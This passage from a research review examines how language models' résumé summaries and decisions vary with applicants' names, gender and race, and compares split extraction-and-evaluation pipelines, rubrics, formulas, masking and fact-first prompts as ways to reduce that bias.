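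Noise probably does not fully explain the changes in Gemma's summaries, because large changes in agency were more common after name swaps than after reruns. Even so, more than half of the large changes after name swaps would have occurred without a swap. The published figures are not enough to determine how this carries over to the hiring scores.

The researchers also checked whether any name group scored highest or lowest unusually often in the groups whose evaluative sentences varied most. None did, which they take as evidence of symmetric instability. Pure noise, which wouldn't violate counterfactual fairness, would produce the same result.

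For the same reason, their description of the flip rates as a "conservative" lower bound on real-world bias is hard to accept. They argue that real résumés contain demographic cues that synthetic ones lack, such as writing style. Those cues could well make the true effect larger, but subtracting the noise would make it smaller. They also compare their flip rates of 5% to 10% with the 50% gap in callbacks from Bertrand and Mullainathan's field experiment. The two aren't directly comparable, because a callback gap measures how much one group loses on balance, whereas a flip rate counts changes in both directions.

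### Do more active descriptions get higher scores?

Nghiem and colleagues next tested whether the evaluative sentences that differed most in tone also received the most different scores. For every pair of names in a matched group, they took the absolute difference in fit score and related it to the differences in subjectivity and agency:

|ΔFit| = a + b₁|ΔSubjectivity| + b₂|ΔAgency|

| | GPT-4o-mini judge | Gemma 2 9B judge |
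|---|---|---|
| a (constant) | 0.225 | 0.177 |
| b₁ (subjectivity) | 0.453 | 0.563 |
| b₂ (agency) | 1.408 | 2.415 |
| Share of variation explained | 9.1% | 16.6% |

A difference in agency of 0.169, the tail threshold for Gemma's summaries, goes with an extra 0.24-point difference in the GPT judge's scores and an extra 0.41-point difference in the Gemma judge's. These differences are enough to change some decisions near a cut-off. But even sentences with identical agency and subjectivity are expected to differ in score by about 0.2 points, and the two measures together explain less than 20% of the variation.

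The regression also can't show that tone caused the difference in scores. Sentences that differ in agency often mention different experience too, and a judge may score one kind of experience higher. The equation uses absolute differences, so it doesn't test whether the more active description gets the higher score.

The experiment by Keita and colleagues gives better evidence on this point because it varied descriptive words separately from names. Replacing stereotypically female descriptions with stereotypically male ones raised salary estimates by 1.0% to 2.9% across all four models, whether the model played an ordinary recruiter or a senior HR expert. GPT-4o-mini's estimate rose by 1.0% in the first role and 1.5% in the second, while the name itself had no statistically significant effect in either role.

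So at least one of the two judge models responds to such wording, and it can do so without reacting measurably to the name. This doesn't show that it rewards an active tone, because the swapped descriptions included job-like phrases such as "technical lead" and "people manager", which an employer might reasonably value differently. The words also appeared in a résumé, and the outcome was a salary, not a fit score.

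### Does the verdict still matter when the facts are next to it?

In practice a hiring manager would usually get the whole summary. To see whether an unstable evaluative sentence still affects the score in that case, the researchers selected the roughly 10% of matched groups in which the agency of sentence 4 varied most across names (446 groups for Gemma's summaries). The table gives the share of groups whose fit scores from the GPT judge differed by two or more points.

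| Text | Groups with the most variable evaluative sentences | Other groups |
|---|---|---|
| Résumé | 7.2% | 5.3% |
| Evaluative sentence | 33.9% | 12.1% |
| Full summary | 15.2% | 5.1% |

With full summaries, scores differed by two or more points in 15.2% of the high-variation groups (about 68), compared with 7.2% (about 32) when the judge read the résumés. The average score range from résumés was almost the same in both sets of groups, at 0.53 and 0.54, so these applicants are not just harder to score. Nghiem and colleagues conclude that the evaluative sentence acts as an anchor, pulling the judge's score towards its assessment even when the judge can also read the facts.

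That may be right, but the facts could also be responsible. When the evaluation varies a lot, the choice of facts may also vary a lot, and a judge who ignored the evaluation would still give different scores. The researchers could have separated these effects by attaching different evaluative sentences to the same three factual ones.

The pattern is also much weaker for summaries by GPT-4o-mini. In its high-variation groups, hiring scores differed by two or more points in 7.8% of groups with full summaries and 5.7% with résumés. Even for Gemma, the name is only part of the cause. Of the groups in which a name swap took the agency difference past Gemma's tail threshold, 82% also passed it on a rerun with the same name. If hiring scores are anchored to the evaluative sentence, they pick up whatever instability it has, most of which may be unrelated to demographics.

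### The missing facts-only condition

No judge scored the three factual sentences without the evaluation. This is the most important gap for the proposal to separate fact extraction from evaluation, because the evaluative sentence differs from the full summary in both length and content. A judge given only one sentence has to weigh every phrase in it, so a single factual sentence might produce equally unstable scores. Scoring sentence 1 alone would have been a fair comparison, since it averages 19 words and punctuation marks in Gemma's summaries, against 25 for sentence 4, the evaluation. Without that comparison, the larger score range for evaluative sentences is weak evidence that evaluation is the unstable component.

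Scoring sentences 1 to 3 together would have come close to testing a split pipeline. The model wrote them before the evaluation in sentence 4, so on their own they resemble the output of an extraction step, which the judge would then evaluate in a separate call. The match is imperfect because the model already had the job description and the instruction to argue for a fit, which could have influenced the facts it chose. Since the sentences already existed, the test would have needed only another round of scoring. *Decoupled Analysis-Judging* (2026) uses a similar arrangement to grade creativity tasks, with one model extracting evidence and others scoring it, and reports little variation between repeated scores.

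Even a good result would need careful interpretation, because the full summaries already gave scores about as stable as those from résumés, and part of the remaining variation is noise that separating facts from evaluation wouldn't remove. The factual sentences would also still come from a model that had seen the candidate's name.

Hiding the name from the model that writes the summary would be a hard baseline for the split pipeline to beat, but Nghiem and colleagues didn't test it. Other researchers have studied decisions made from masked summaries. The eight versions of a résumé differ only in the name, so deleting it before the model writes the summary would remove every effect of the name, even with a single-pass summary. A split pipeline could at best match that here, and could do better only with documents that also contain demographic proxies.

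## How a split pipeline is built

A split pipeline has more components than a system that only deletes names, and any of them can fail. In a full version, an extractor fills in a fixed set of fields, called the evidence record, and a checker compares each entry with the source document. The record then goes to an evaluator that has no access to the source.

### One résumé, step by step

Denise Reed's résumé has five lines:

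1. Denise Reed
2. Front desk, Hillside Clinic, 2019–2025
3. Scheduled shifts for eight receptionists
4. Coordinated the move of patient records to a new computer system
5. Certificate in bookkeeping

Before anyone applies, the clinic turns its job advertisement into a schema, a list of fields to fill in for every applicant. The extractor, a language model, receives the schema and the résumé. For each field, it returns either a value and the résumé line that supports it, or "not stated". A checker then adds the last column.

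| Field | Extractor's value | Source | Checker's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work in a clinic | Six years, front desk | Line 2 | Supported |
| Staff scheduling | Eight receptionists | Line 3 | Supported |
| Staff management | Led a team of eight | Line 3 | Not supported |
| Financial training | Bookkeeping certificate | Line 5 | Supported |
| Budget responsibility | Not stated | None | Nothing to check |
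| Projects | Coordinated the move of patient records | Line 4 | Supported |

The checker receives one value and one source line at a time. A text search can confirm that the line is in the résumé, and a model such as MiniCheck can estimate whether the line supports the value. Nothing in line 3 shows that Reed led anyone, so the pipeline changes "led a team of eight" to "not stated". A strict checker will also delete some true facts, because MiniCheck often gives faithful paraphrases a low score. Requiring the extractor to copy the résumé's words avoids part of this problem.

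Empty fields are harder to check. If the extractor overlooks line 5, the record will have "not stated" under financial training, and the checker will have no passage to compare it with. A second search of the résumé for every empty field would catch some of these omissions. Even without that search, omissions are easier to find in a schema than in prose, because each one leaves a blank in a known place. An auditor can run the same résumé under eight names and count how often each field changes.

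The evaluator receives the six checked values and the job requirements. It doesn't need the name or the source lines. The source lines can stay in a log for auditors.

### The version Nghiem and colleagues suggest

Nghiem and colleagues describe their own version in one line of an appendix. A validated extractor writes sentences 1 to 3, and a second step writes the evaluative sentence under style constraints. They don't explain what validation involves, list any constraints, or specify whether the second step still receives the résumé. If it does, the name can still influence the evaluation, and the system isn't a split pipeline in the sense used here.

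An extractor that writes three sentences of prose can also choose which experience to mention, whereas a schema requires an entry for every field. Style constraints, such as a ban on adjectives or a standard sentence form, could reduce differences in tone but would not remove this choice. The two sentences in the chief executive example mentioned different experience, and both could pass a ban on adjectives.

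Constraining coverage would help more, for example by requiring the sentence to address every job requirement in a fixed order. Reed's sentence would then read, "The applicant has clinic experience, staff scheduling, financial training and one project, but no stated staff management or budget responsibility." This format is dull to read, but it leaves little room to flatter or belittle anyone.

### Three kinds of evaluator

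The simplest evaluator is a second model call that reads the record and returns a score, a sentence or both. It can handle combinations nobody planned for. For example, it can recognise that six years of scheduling other people's shifts partly prepares someone to manage them. However, its scores vary between runs, and nobody can see how much weight it gives to each fact.

The weights may even depend on who the applicant is. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) found that when a model scored freelancers' profiles, the same characteristic, such as experience, changed the score by different amounts depending on gender, ethnic origin and education level. These differences were smaller than the main effects of professional characteristics, which explained about 90% of the variation in scores. An evaluator can't apply different standards to men and women if the record contains no clue to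 gender, but a proxy for gender in one of the fields could be enough to let it do so.

A written rubric breaks the judgement into small questions, such as "Has the applicant managed staff?" A model can answer them all in one call or each in its own call. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) describes separate calls as the common arrangement for open-ended tasks, with a short critique before each yes-or-no verdict. Separate calls cost more, but they prevent a favourable answer to one question from influencing the next.

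Narrower questions aren't always easier for a model. In *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026), models agreed most closely with human markers on a dataset that asked for one overall score, and scoring six dimensions at once was harder. The two tasks used different essays, so the comparison is rough.

The third option is a formula, which needs no model at the evaluation step. People can choose the weights in advance (a fixed formula), or a statistical procedure can estimate them from past decisions or outcomes (a fitted formula). Here is a fixed formula for the clinic job, applied to Reed's record with and without the checker's correction.

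| Requirement | Points available | With the check | Without the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three years or more in a clinic | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Staff scheduling | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Staff management | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Financial training | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Budget responsibility | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Completed a project | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 10 | 5 | 8 |

With a cut-off of 7, Reed gets an interview only if the record includes "led a team of eight". The formula always gives the same total for the same record, so it adds no decoding noise, and all the remaining risk is in the extractor. If the extractor records scheduling as leadership for Thomas but not for Denise, the formula gives him three extra points every time.

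Rubrics and formulas also work together: a model answers the items, and a formula adds up the answers.

### Evidence from human judges

Psychologists have compared judgement with formulas for almost a century. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a study of 3,000 parolees in Illinois, counting how many of 21 factors were favourable for each person. Three prison psychiatrists predicted success on parole slightly better than his count did, but were much worse at predicting failure and left many cases undecided.

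The psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 such comparisons in 1954 and found the formula at least as accurate in every one. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) extended the review to 136 studies. The formula was clearly better in 64, the two methods were about equal in 64, and the human judges were better in 8. But in most of the studies, the judges had more information than the formula.

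Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues (2013) pooled 17 studies of hiring and university admissions in *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*. Scores from formulas correlated with later job performance at 0.44, and experts' overall judgements at 0.28. For university grades, the correlations were 0.58 and 0.48. They conclude that people are good at collecting information but poor at combining it, partly because they weight the same fact differently from one candidate to the next. A fixed formula removes this inconsistency. However, these results concern only accuracy, and an accurate formula can still disadvantage a group.

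The inputs in these studies were often impressions rather than hard facts. Grove and Meehl describe a 1941 scale that combined 30 ratings, some of them highly interpretive, to predict how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. Among patients who went into remission, the scale was right for 90% and the psychiatric staff for 52%. So a formula can do well even when its inputs contain a good deal of judgement, and its success is not evidence that the extracted facts are neutral.

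Separate ratings can also improve a judgement that people still make themselves. *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* (Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony, 2019) describes how Daniel Kahneman redesigned the Israeli Army's recruitment interview in 1956. Interviewers had been giving each recruit one overall rating, which predicted later success poorly. Kahneman had them score six attributes separately, including punctuality, sociability and sense of duty. The average of the six scores predicted performance better than the old overall rating, and combining that average with an intuitive rating made after the six scores gave the best predictions. The interviewers met every recruit in person, so the improvement can't have come from hiding recruits' identities.

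The two traditions differ on the last step. Kahneman and colleagues advise companies to define the attributes in advance, rate each one independently, and only then make an overall judgement, without explicit weights. Earlier research that Kuncel and colleagues cite suggests that experts' insights usually add little or nothing to the formula. A pipeline designer faces the same choice in deciding whether a model may adjust a rubric total. Any adjustment brings back decoding noise, so it is justified only if it improves accuracy.

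### Combining several sources

A résumé is one document, but an application may also include references, interview notes and test results. Wu (2026), in *Split the Labor*, proposes having a model read each source separately and then combining the results with fixed arithmetic. Each reading returns four fields:

- Hypothesis: the conclusion that the source supports, such as "can manage staff"
- Reliability: a coarse grade for how far to trust the reading
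- Rationale: the reason for the conclusion
- Provenance: the source it came from

Wu bases the reliability grade on things anyone can observe, such as whether the source is long enough to be informative and whether the model gave a rationale grounded in it. The grade doesn't use the model's stated confidence, because such statements are poorly calibrated.

The design also lets the system abstain. A reader can return "insufficient evidence" for one source, and the combining rule can return no conclusion when the total is too low. A single model call that must produce a verdict will do so even when the evidence is weak. For Reed, the system could report that the evidence doesn't establish whether she has managed staff, and leave that question to a person.

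In a split pipeline, the model can no longer connect facts across sources, someone has to estimate how reliable the readings are, and the format needs maintenance whenever the prompts change. Wu considers splitting worthwhile despite these drawbacks under four conditions: the number of sources varies between cases, some sources are much more reliable than others, users must be able to trace each conclusion, and a wrong answer is worse than no answer. When the sources are few, similar and undisputed, Wu recommends putting everything in one prompt.

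A single résumé does not meet the first two conditions, but traceability and abstention can still justify separating extraction from evaluation. Reducing bias can also justify it, though Wu does not give that reason.

### Count-scale drift

Many systems that split their sources add up points and compare the total with a fixed threshold. Suppose a clinic asks Reed's former supervisors whether she can manage staff, and requires two positive answers. She passes whether two of three supervisors say yes or two of six, although in the second case four did not endorse her.

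In Wu's example, a source supports a conclusion with probability α = 0.9 if the conclusion is true and β = 0.2 if it is false. The probability that the conclusion is true, before reading any sources, is π = 0.2, so the starting odds are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. Each source that supports the conclusion multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.2 = 4.5, and each source that doesn't multiplies them by 0.1/0.8 = 0.125.

- Two of three: 0.25 × 4.5² × 0.125 = 0.633, a probability of about 0.39
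- Two of six: 0.25 × 4.5² × 0.125⁴ = 0.0012, a probability of about 0.001

The point total is the same, but the probabilities differ by a factor of about 300. In general, if k of n sources support the conclusion,

log-odds = log(π / (1 − π)) + k log(α / β) + (n − k) log((1 − α) / (1 − β))

The last term is negative, so every additional silent source lowers the probability while the point total stays the same. A fixed threshold therefore accepts weaker cases as the number of sources grows, which Wu calls count-scale drift. The drift is faster when readers are more reliable, because their silence is stronger evidence against the conclusion.

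The problem arises only when an omission is informative. If a reference letter was never meant to cover staff management, the fact that it doesn't mention it is not evidence against Reed. Likewise, a past job without management duties doesn't show that she had none in another job. Drift is therefore a greater danger when several people or models answer the same question than when a formula counts achievements on a résumé.

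Giving better sources more points solves the problem only if the points match the strength of the evidence. Wu's own system gives 0.3 points to weaker readings and 1 point to the best ones, and accepts a conclusion that reaches 1 point. In one of Wu's illustrations, the weakest sources have rates of 0.55 and 0.35, and the middle ones 0.75 and 0.25, but both get 0.3 points. Four positive readings from the weakest sources then score 1.2 and pass, although they multiply the odds by only about 6. Three from the middle sources score 0.9 and fail, although they multiply the odds by 27.

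The remedy is to add log-odds instead of points, using measured rates for each reliability grade. This assumes sources err independently, so Wu proposes giving less weight to sources with a common origin.

Drift could also affect demographic groups differently, although Wu doesn't discuss this. Older applicants tend to have more former employers and may have more references, so a fixed count would hold them to a different standard from younger ones. A name swap would not detect this, because both versions of an application have the same number of sources.

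### What Wu measured

Wu, of the software company Atlassian, tested the design on recorded conversations about sales deals. The system had to identify which reasons from a fixed list explained how each deal ended. In the table, precision is the share of the system's chosen reasons that were correct, recall is the share of correct reasons that it found, and F1 combines the two for each deal.

| Method | Precision | Recall | Average F1 |
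|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations in one prompt | 0.645 | 0.607 | 0.614 |
| Each conversation read separately, with earlier ones as context | 0.824 | 0.459 | 0.587 |
| The same, with the most common reason as a fallback | 0.772 | 0.554 | 0.614 |

Separate reading produced fewer false claims but missed more reasons, and the recommended version only tied with the single prompt on F1. Wu acknowledges that 33 deals are too few to establish any ranking. The evaluation also left out every deal whose correct answer was "not determinable", so it can't show whether abstention helps. All the versions that read conversations used the hand-set points, so the remedy for drift remains untested. Wu ran each reading once and so has no measure of noise.

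In a second experiment, a small neural network and a set of decision trees split the task of learning to predict the outcomes of deals that were still open. This split differs from the one between facts and evaluation. On a ranking measure where chance gives 0.185, the combination scored 0.921, compared with 0.805 for a baseline with hand-crafted inputs and 0.316 for a single network. However, the combination had 81 inputs, two of which may partly reveal the outcome, while the single network had only 13 per conversation.

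Neither experiment measured demographic effects. Wu's results concern accuracy and traceability, and the paper contains no name swaps or comparisons between groups.

### Rubrics, formulas and gaps between groups

*Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) reports the closest test of how a rubric and formula affect demographic gaps. Its split pipeline used GPT-5-series models to score 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy on 396 items that admissions staff considered relevant, including coursework, work experience and the content of recommendation letters. The evaluator was a formula that weighted these items, with the weights fitted by regression to admissions officers' scores.

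A fitted formula can learn the prejudice in past decisions. To test this, the researchers biased the training scores on purpose, raising men's and lowering women's by an average of b points on a scale from 4 to 20. For comparison, they fitted the same kind of regression to embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that represent the text of the whole application. They then used language models to rewrite each application as a man's and as a woman's, changing names, pronouns, titles, family terms and gendered organisations. The outcome was the average difference between the two predicted scores:

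expected gap = gap with unbiased training scores + 2b × Δ

Δ measures how much more male a statistical model rates an application when it is rewritten as a man's than when it is rewritten as a woman's. For the embeddings, Δ was 0.91 and the gap with unbiased scores was 0.64 points in women's favour. With b = 1, the expected gap is −0.64 + 1.82, or about 1.2 points in men's favour. At b = 2.5, a class made up of the top 20% contained almost no women. With the rubric, the gap was close to zero at every level of bias, because the formula had hardly any information about gender to learn from.

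Masking also passes this test, because removing the gendered words makes both versions of an application identical. But a statistical model could still predict applicants' gender with an accuracy of 0.81 from the masked applications, compared with 0.62 from the rubric scores, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A formula trained on biased data can exploit such traces of gender. The rubric also produced the classes with the most even gender balance and the highest original admissions scores. This is good evidence that a carefully chosen record can have advantages over masking.

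The study by Isley and colleagues is weaker evidence for splitting a summary, because it compared the split pipeline with a regression on embeddings rather than a single-pass summary, and the bias was artificial. Isley and colleagues had the models rescore the rewritten essays, résumés and letters, so their test covers extraction as well as the formula. But they measured the average gap, in which score changes in opposite directions cancel out. Comparing results with the original admissions scores also favours the rubric, because the same admissions staff helped design it.

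A rubric also can't remove bias that works through a legitimate item. When the researchers biased the training scores in favour of economics, business and engineering graduates, most of whom were men, the rewriting test still found no gap. But the quality of the admitted class fell as the bias grew, because the formula had learned to reward those subjects.

*Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025) compares evaluators on about 10,000 real pairs of candidates and jobs. A parser first removed personal details from each résumé and sorted the rest into skills, experience and education. One evaluator was Match Score, a model trained on past hiring data and made by Eightfold, the hiring software company where the researchers work. The others were language models from 2024 and 2025, which scored each pair against six written criteria.

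The researchers counted candidates at or above each system's median score as selected, then divided the lowest group's selection rate by the highest group's. A ratio of 1 means equal rates, and US regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. Across racial groups, Match Score's ratio was 0.957. DeepSeek R1 had the highest ratio among the language models, at 0.809, and GPT-4o's was 0.774. For gender, GPT-4o's ratio was closer to 1 than Match Score's, at 0.997 against 0.933. Match Score was also better at predicting which candidates had succeeded.

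All the systems received the same masked and parsed résumés, so neither masking nor extraction explains the difference between them. That difference could come from the fitted model, its training on hiring data, or safeguards that the company doesn't describe in detail. The parser passed on the résumé's masked text as well as the extracted lists, so the evaluators saw more than a strict evidence record would contain. Because the ratios compare different people, part of each gap may reflect differences in qualifications.

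## Decisions made from masked summaries

In *Discrimination by LLMs*, Huijzer and Chen (2025) set out to measure bias in summaries, but they also came close to testing a split pipeline. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o decide on the same requests both from the full text, which showed the person's age, gender and background, and from a summary in which a script had masked those details. Decisions from the full requests favoured some groups, while decisions from the masked summaries hardly did. Masking alone could have produced this result, but the experiment didn't test masking separately.

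### The same request by two routes

Huijzer did the research during an internship at UWV, the Dutch government agency for employment and social security. The requests came from *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell and colleagues, 2023), which supplies 70 templates of about 120 words each. Each template describes someone who wants something, such as a mortgage, a work visa or a job offer, gives arguments on both sides, and asks whether to approve the request.

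Huijzer and Chen filled every template with three ages (25, 45 and 65), two genders and six backgrounds (Dutch, Turkish, Moroccan, European-American, African-American and Mexican). One version of each combination stated gender and background explicitly, and four others implied them only through a name. They produced every version in English and Dutch.

For the direct decision, the model could answer only "Yes" or "No", and the researchers recorded the probability of "Yes". For the other method, the model first summarised the request, and a script masked the demographic words in the summary. The researchers then asked the model the decision question again, giving it only the masked summary. They generated each summary twice because the setting they used for summaries allows random word choices.

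They fitted the same regression to both sets of decisions:

log(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β₁ × gender + β₂ × background + β₃ × age + u

Here y is the probability of "Yes", and u allows for some requests being easier to approve than others. The reference person is a 65-year-old European-American man. Each coefficient gives the change in the log-odds of "Yes" when one of his attributes changes, so zero means no difference. A coefficient of 0.327 multiplies the odds by e^0.327, or 1.39. That raises a 50% chance of approval to 58%, and a 90% chance to about 93%.

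These are the coefficients for English requests that stated gender and background:

| Compared with the reference man | GPT-4o, direct | GPT-4o, masked summary | GPT-3.5, direct | GPT-3.5, masked summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African-American | 0.327 | −0.001 | 0.157 | 0.060 |
| Mexican | 0.034 | 0.014 | −0.107 | 0.003 |
| Dutch | 0.039 | −0.033 | −0.058 | 0.019 |
| Moroccan | 0.007 | 0.001 | −0.087 | 0.011 |
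| Turkish | −0.029 | −0.049 | −0.130 | −0.034 |
| Woman | 0.107 | −0.003 | 0.194 | 0.015 |
| Age 45 | 0.045 | 0.007 | 0.079 | 0.076 |
| Age 25 | 0.235 | 0.011 | 0.186 | 0.081 |

GPT-4o's three largest coefficients fell almost to zero. In Dutch, its African-American coefficient fell from 0.407 to 0.074.

The direct effects mattered mainly in close cases. GPT-4o gave nearly all the probability to one answer on 52 of the 70 English requests that stated gender and background. On the other 18, its average probability of "Yes" was 7.6 percentage points higher for African-American than for European-American people, compared with 2.5 points across all 70.

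One significant difference remained in the decisions from summaries, with GPT-3.5 in English favouring 25-year-olds over 65-year-olds. The paper is inconsistent about whether this happened in the requests that implied gender and background through a name (a coefficient of 0.049, in the results section) or in the requests that stated them (0.081, in the conclusion). Even the larger coefficient would only raise a 50% chance to 52%. With 64 coefficients tested at the 5% level, chance alone would produce about three significant results, and Huijzer and Chen accept that this one may be a false alarm.

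### How close this comes to a test of the split

Huijzer and Chen used the second decision to test whether differences between summaries would affect an outcome, which comparing their wording or sentiment can't establish. If a model had kept more of the favourable arguments for women, for instance, decisions based on its summaries should have favoured women too.

To do this, they built most of a split pipeline. One call condensed the document, and a separate call made the evaluation from that summary, without seeing the original. The summary was free text with no fixed fields, and nothing checked it against the request, so extraction was less constrained than it would be with an evidence record. The extractor also had the person's age, gender and background. The near-zero coefficients therefore bear on a central worry about the proposal, because they suggest that, on average, these two models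 did not slant the facts even with access to the person's identity.

The experiment can't show that splitting the work removed the bias in the direct decisions, because it lacks two conditions. In the first, the model would decide from the full request with the demographic words masked. All versions would then be identical, as with the résumés that Nghiem and colleagues used, so masking without a summary would do at least as well on this measure. In the second, the model would decide from an unmasked summary. If GPT-4o still preferred African-American applicants in that condition, masking alone would explain why the bias disappeared.

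Tamkin and colleagues provide some evidence about the second condition. They rewrote the requests as formal bulleted lists of facts but left in the person's identity. Claude 2.0, a model from 2023, then showed the same pattern of demographic effects, but they were smaller. A plain list of facts may therefore weaken the bias a little, but it doesn't remove it while identity is visible.

The summaries also changed the decisions themselves. For the reference man and a typical English request, GPT-4o's probability of "Yes", as estimated by the regression, was 88% when it decided directly and 49% when it decided from the summary. The summaries apparently left out something that had favoured approval. Huijzer and Chen don't report how well the two sets of decisions agreed. They need to, because a model that ignored the merits of a case would also treat all groups alike. The Dutch results are more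 reassuring on this point because GPT-4o's probability fell only from 88% to 80%, and most of the group differences still disappeared.

The coefficients are also averages over 70 requests, so they could hide symmetric instability like that which Nghiem and colleagues reported in hiring scores. Huijzer and Chen had two summaries of every text and could have checked whether decisions varied more between groups than between repeated summaries, but they report only the averages. The templates contain few of the proxies that survive masking in real documents.

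Both models are now old, and later models don't show the same direct bias that masking removed. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured White names by 2.1 percentage points and men's names by 1.9. None of the later models significantly favoured White or men's names, and most leaned towards Black and women's names. The direction of bias also depends on the task, since even GPT-3.5 favoured African-American people and women in Huijzer and Chen's experiment. If a current model has no average gap in its direct decisions, a masked summary would have no directional bias to remove.

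### Asking for the separation in one prompt

Huijzer and Chen also tried a cheaper method, which keeps a single call and tells the model to establish the facts before it decides. Their most effective prompt told the model to "rigorously identify the relevant information, entirely free from any demographic influences" and then decide only on that basis. On average, it cut the largest gap between groups on each request by about 27%.

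The prompt combined these steps with a set of equality rules, which required the same answer whatever the person's age, name, gender, race or ethnicity, and with an instruction to act as an expert in unbiased decisions. The researchers also tested the rules and the role without the steps. Comparing that version with the full prompt would isolate the effect of the fact-first instruction, but they reported a number only for the full prompt. The model also still had to answer with a single word, so it never wrote down any facts.

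The 27% and the near-zero coefficients come from different measures, so comparing them doesn't show that separate calls work far better. The largest gap on a request counts differences in any direction, while the regression lets opposite differences cancel. Masked summaries might look less impressive on the largest gap, which is the stricter measure.

For summaries, Huijzer and Chen tested an additional instruction to write an extractive summary "using only sentences or phrases directly taken from the original text". This would limit differences in wording but not in which passages are selected. They reported mitigation results only for the direct decisions, because ordinary summaries had shown almost no average bias and they saw little to reduce. It is still unknown whether copying makes summaries of the same case more alike across groups.

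### Instructions compared with separate calls

Designs that use one model call to clean the input and another to answer date to at least 2023. In *System 2 Attention (is something you might need too)* (Weston and Sukhbaatar, 2023), a model rewrites its input without the irrelevant parts, then answers from the rewrite alone. The method targets distracting text of any kind.

Christian and Mazor (2026) applied the idea to race and gender in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*. They adapted 65 scenarios from Tamkin and colleagues' dataset so that the versions of each differed only in race, gender and the grammar that depends on them. They also wrote a blind version of each scenario, which left out race and used "they" as the pronoun. The models were Qwen2.5-7B (2024) and GPT-4.1 (2025). The table shows how far, on average,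 each model's log-odds of "Yes" were from its log-odds on the blind version.

| What the model was told | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about bias | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Don't discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Decide as if you didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Decide only from a redacted rewrite in the same conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |

The last row comes closest to separating extraction from evaluation within one conversation. The researchers asked the model to rewrite the scenario without race or gender. They then inserted a correct rewrite as if the model had produced it, so the extraction had no errors, and asked the model to decide from the rewrite alone. Race and gender no longer had a significant average effect on the answers, but GPT-4.1's answers were almost twice as far from its blind answers as they were with no instruction.

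This distance measures more than demographic bias. An instruction that makes a model more willing to say "Yes" to everyone also increases it, and GPT-4.1 did become more positive after the rewrite. A large change in log-odds may also leave the answer unchanged if the model was already nearly certain. So the experiment shows that the models couldn't decide as though they had never seen the person's race and gender, but not that they treated the groups more differently than before. To show that, Christian and Mazor would have had to report how much the answers varied among the eight versions of each scenario.

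They then gave the models a tool for sending a prompt to a fresh copy of themselves. When told to ignore race and gender, or to decide as if they didn't know either, the models used the tool in 8% to 35% of cases, and they masked the prompts unreliably. GPT-4.1 never mentioned race or gender explicitly in these calls, but it left gendered pronouns in 18% to 33% of them, and Qwen did so in 65% to 78%.

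When the researchers supplied the answer from a properly redacted call, both models usually adopted it. The significant group differences disappeared, and the final answers were closer to the blind ones than under any of the instructions. But the model that gave the final answer still had the person's race and gender and sometimes overruled the blind answer, which the evaluator in a split pipeline can't do.

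The separate call worked by hiding race and gender. Christian and Mazor didn't test a separate call that included them, so their results don't show whether separation alone would help. The results do suggest a practical reason to use separate calls, because a new call can omit this information entirely, whereas it stays in the conversation if the model is only told to disregard it.

### Fact-first prompts in newer models

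In other recent experiments, the model could write out its steps. In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) tested a fact-first prompt for emergency triage, where each patient gets an urgency level from 1 (most urgent) to 5. They added invented first names to patient records from a Boston hospital and made 9,346 pairs that differed only in the patient's gender and name. The prompt told the model to identify the main complaint, check the vital signs, consider what resources the patient would need, and only then assign a level. The flip rate here is the percentage of pairs in which the two versions got different levels.

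| Model | Plain prompt | Fact-first prompt | Fairness instruction | Name, age and gender removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7 | 11.6 | 11.7 | 0.5 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8 | 63.9 | 48.9 | 63.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0 | 57.5 | 11.3 | 11.9 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7 | 46.9 | 34.3 | 13.5 |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9 | 46.9 | 38.1 | 4.8 |

The fact-first prompt raised the flip rate in four of the five models. The exception, Gemini-3-Flash, put 93% of patients in the most urgent level, so its answers could not vary much. All five models agreed less with the levels that hospital staff had assigned. Young and Matthews suggest that models asked to go through the risk factors treat each one as a further reason for urgency.

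It is uncertain how much of the increase is due to gender. Removing the name, age and gender should make both versions of a patient identical, so the flips in the last column are probably decoding noise, although Young and Matthews interpret them as a sign that masking works for some models and not for others. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave different levels to identical texts about as often as to a man and a woman with the same symptoms. The study has no comparable check for the fact-first prompt, and small random differences can grow more in longer answers.

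Noise should affect men and women equally, though, and DeepSeek's flips went against women more often. With the plain prompt, it rated the woman as less urgent 2.15 times as often as the man. The fact-first prompt lowered this ratio to 1.35 but produced far more flips. Directional bias, measured as flips against women minus flips against men, roughly doubled from 4.4% of pairs to 8.6%.

The prompt did not fully separate facts from evaluation, because deciding how serious a complaint is or what resources it needs already takes judgement. The model also saw the patient's gender throughout. A prompt that asked only for facts before asking for a decision might give better results.

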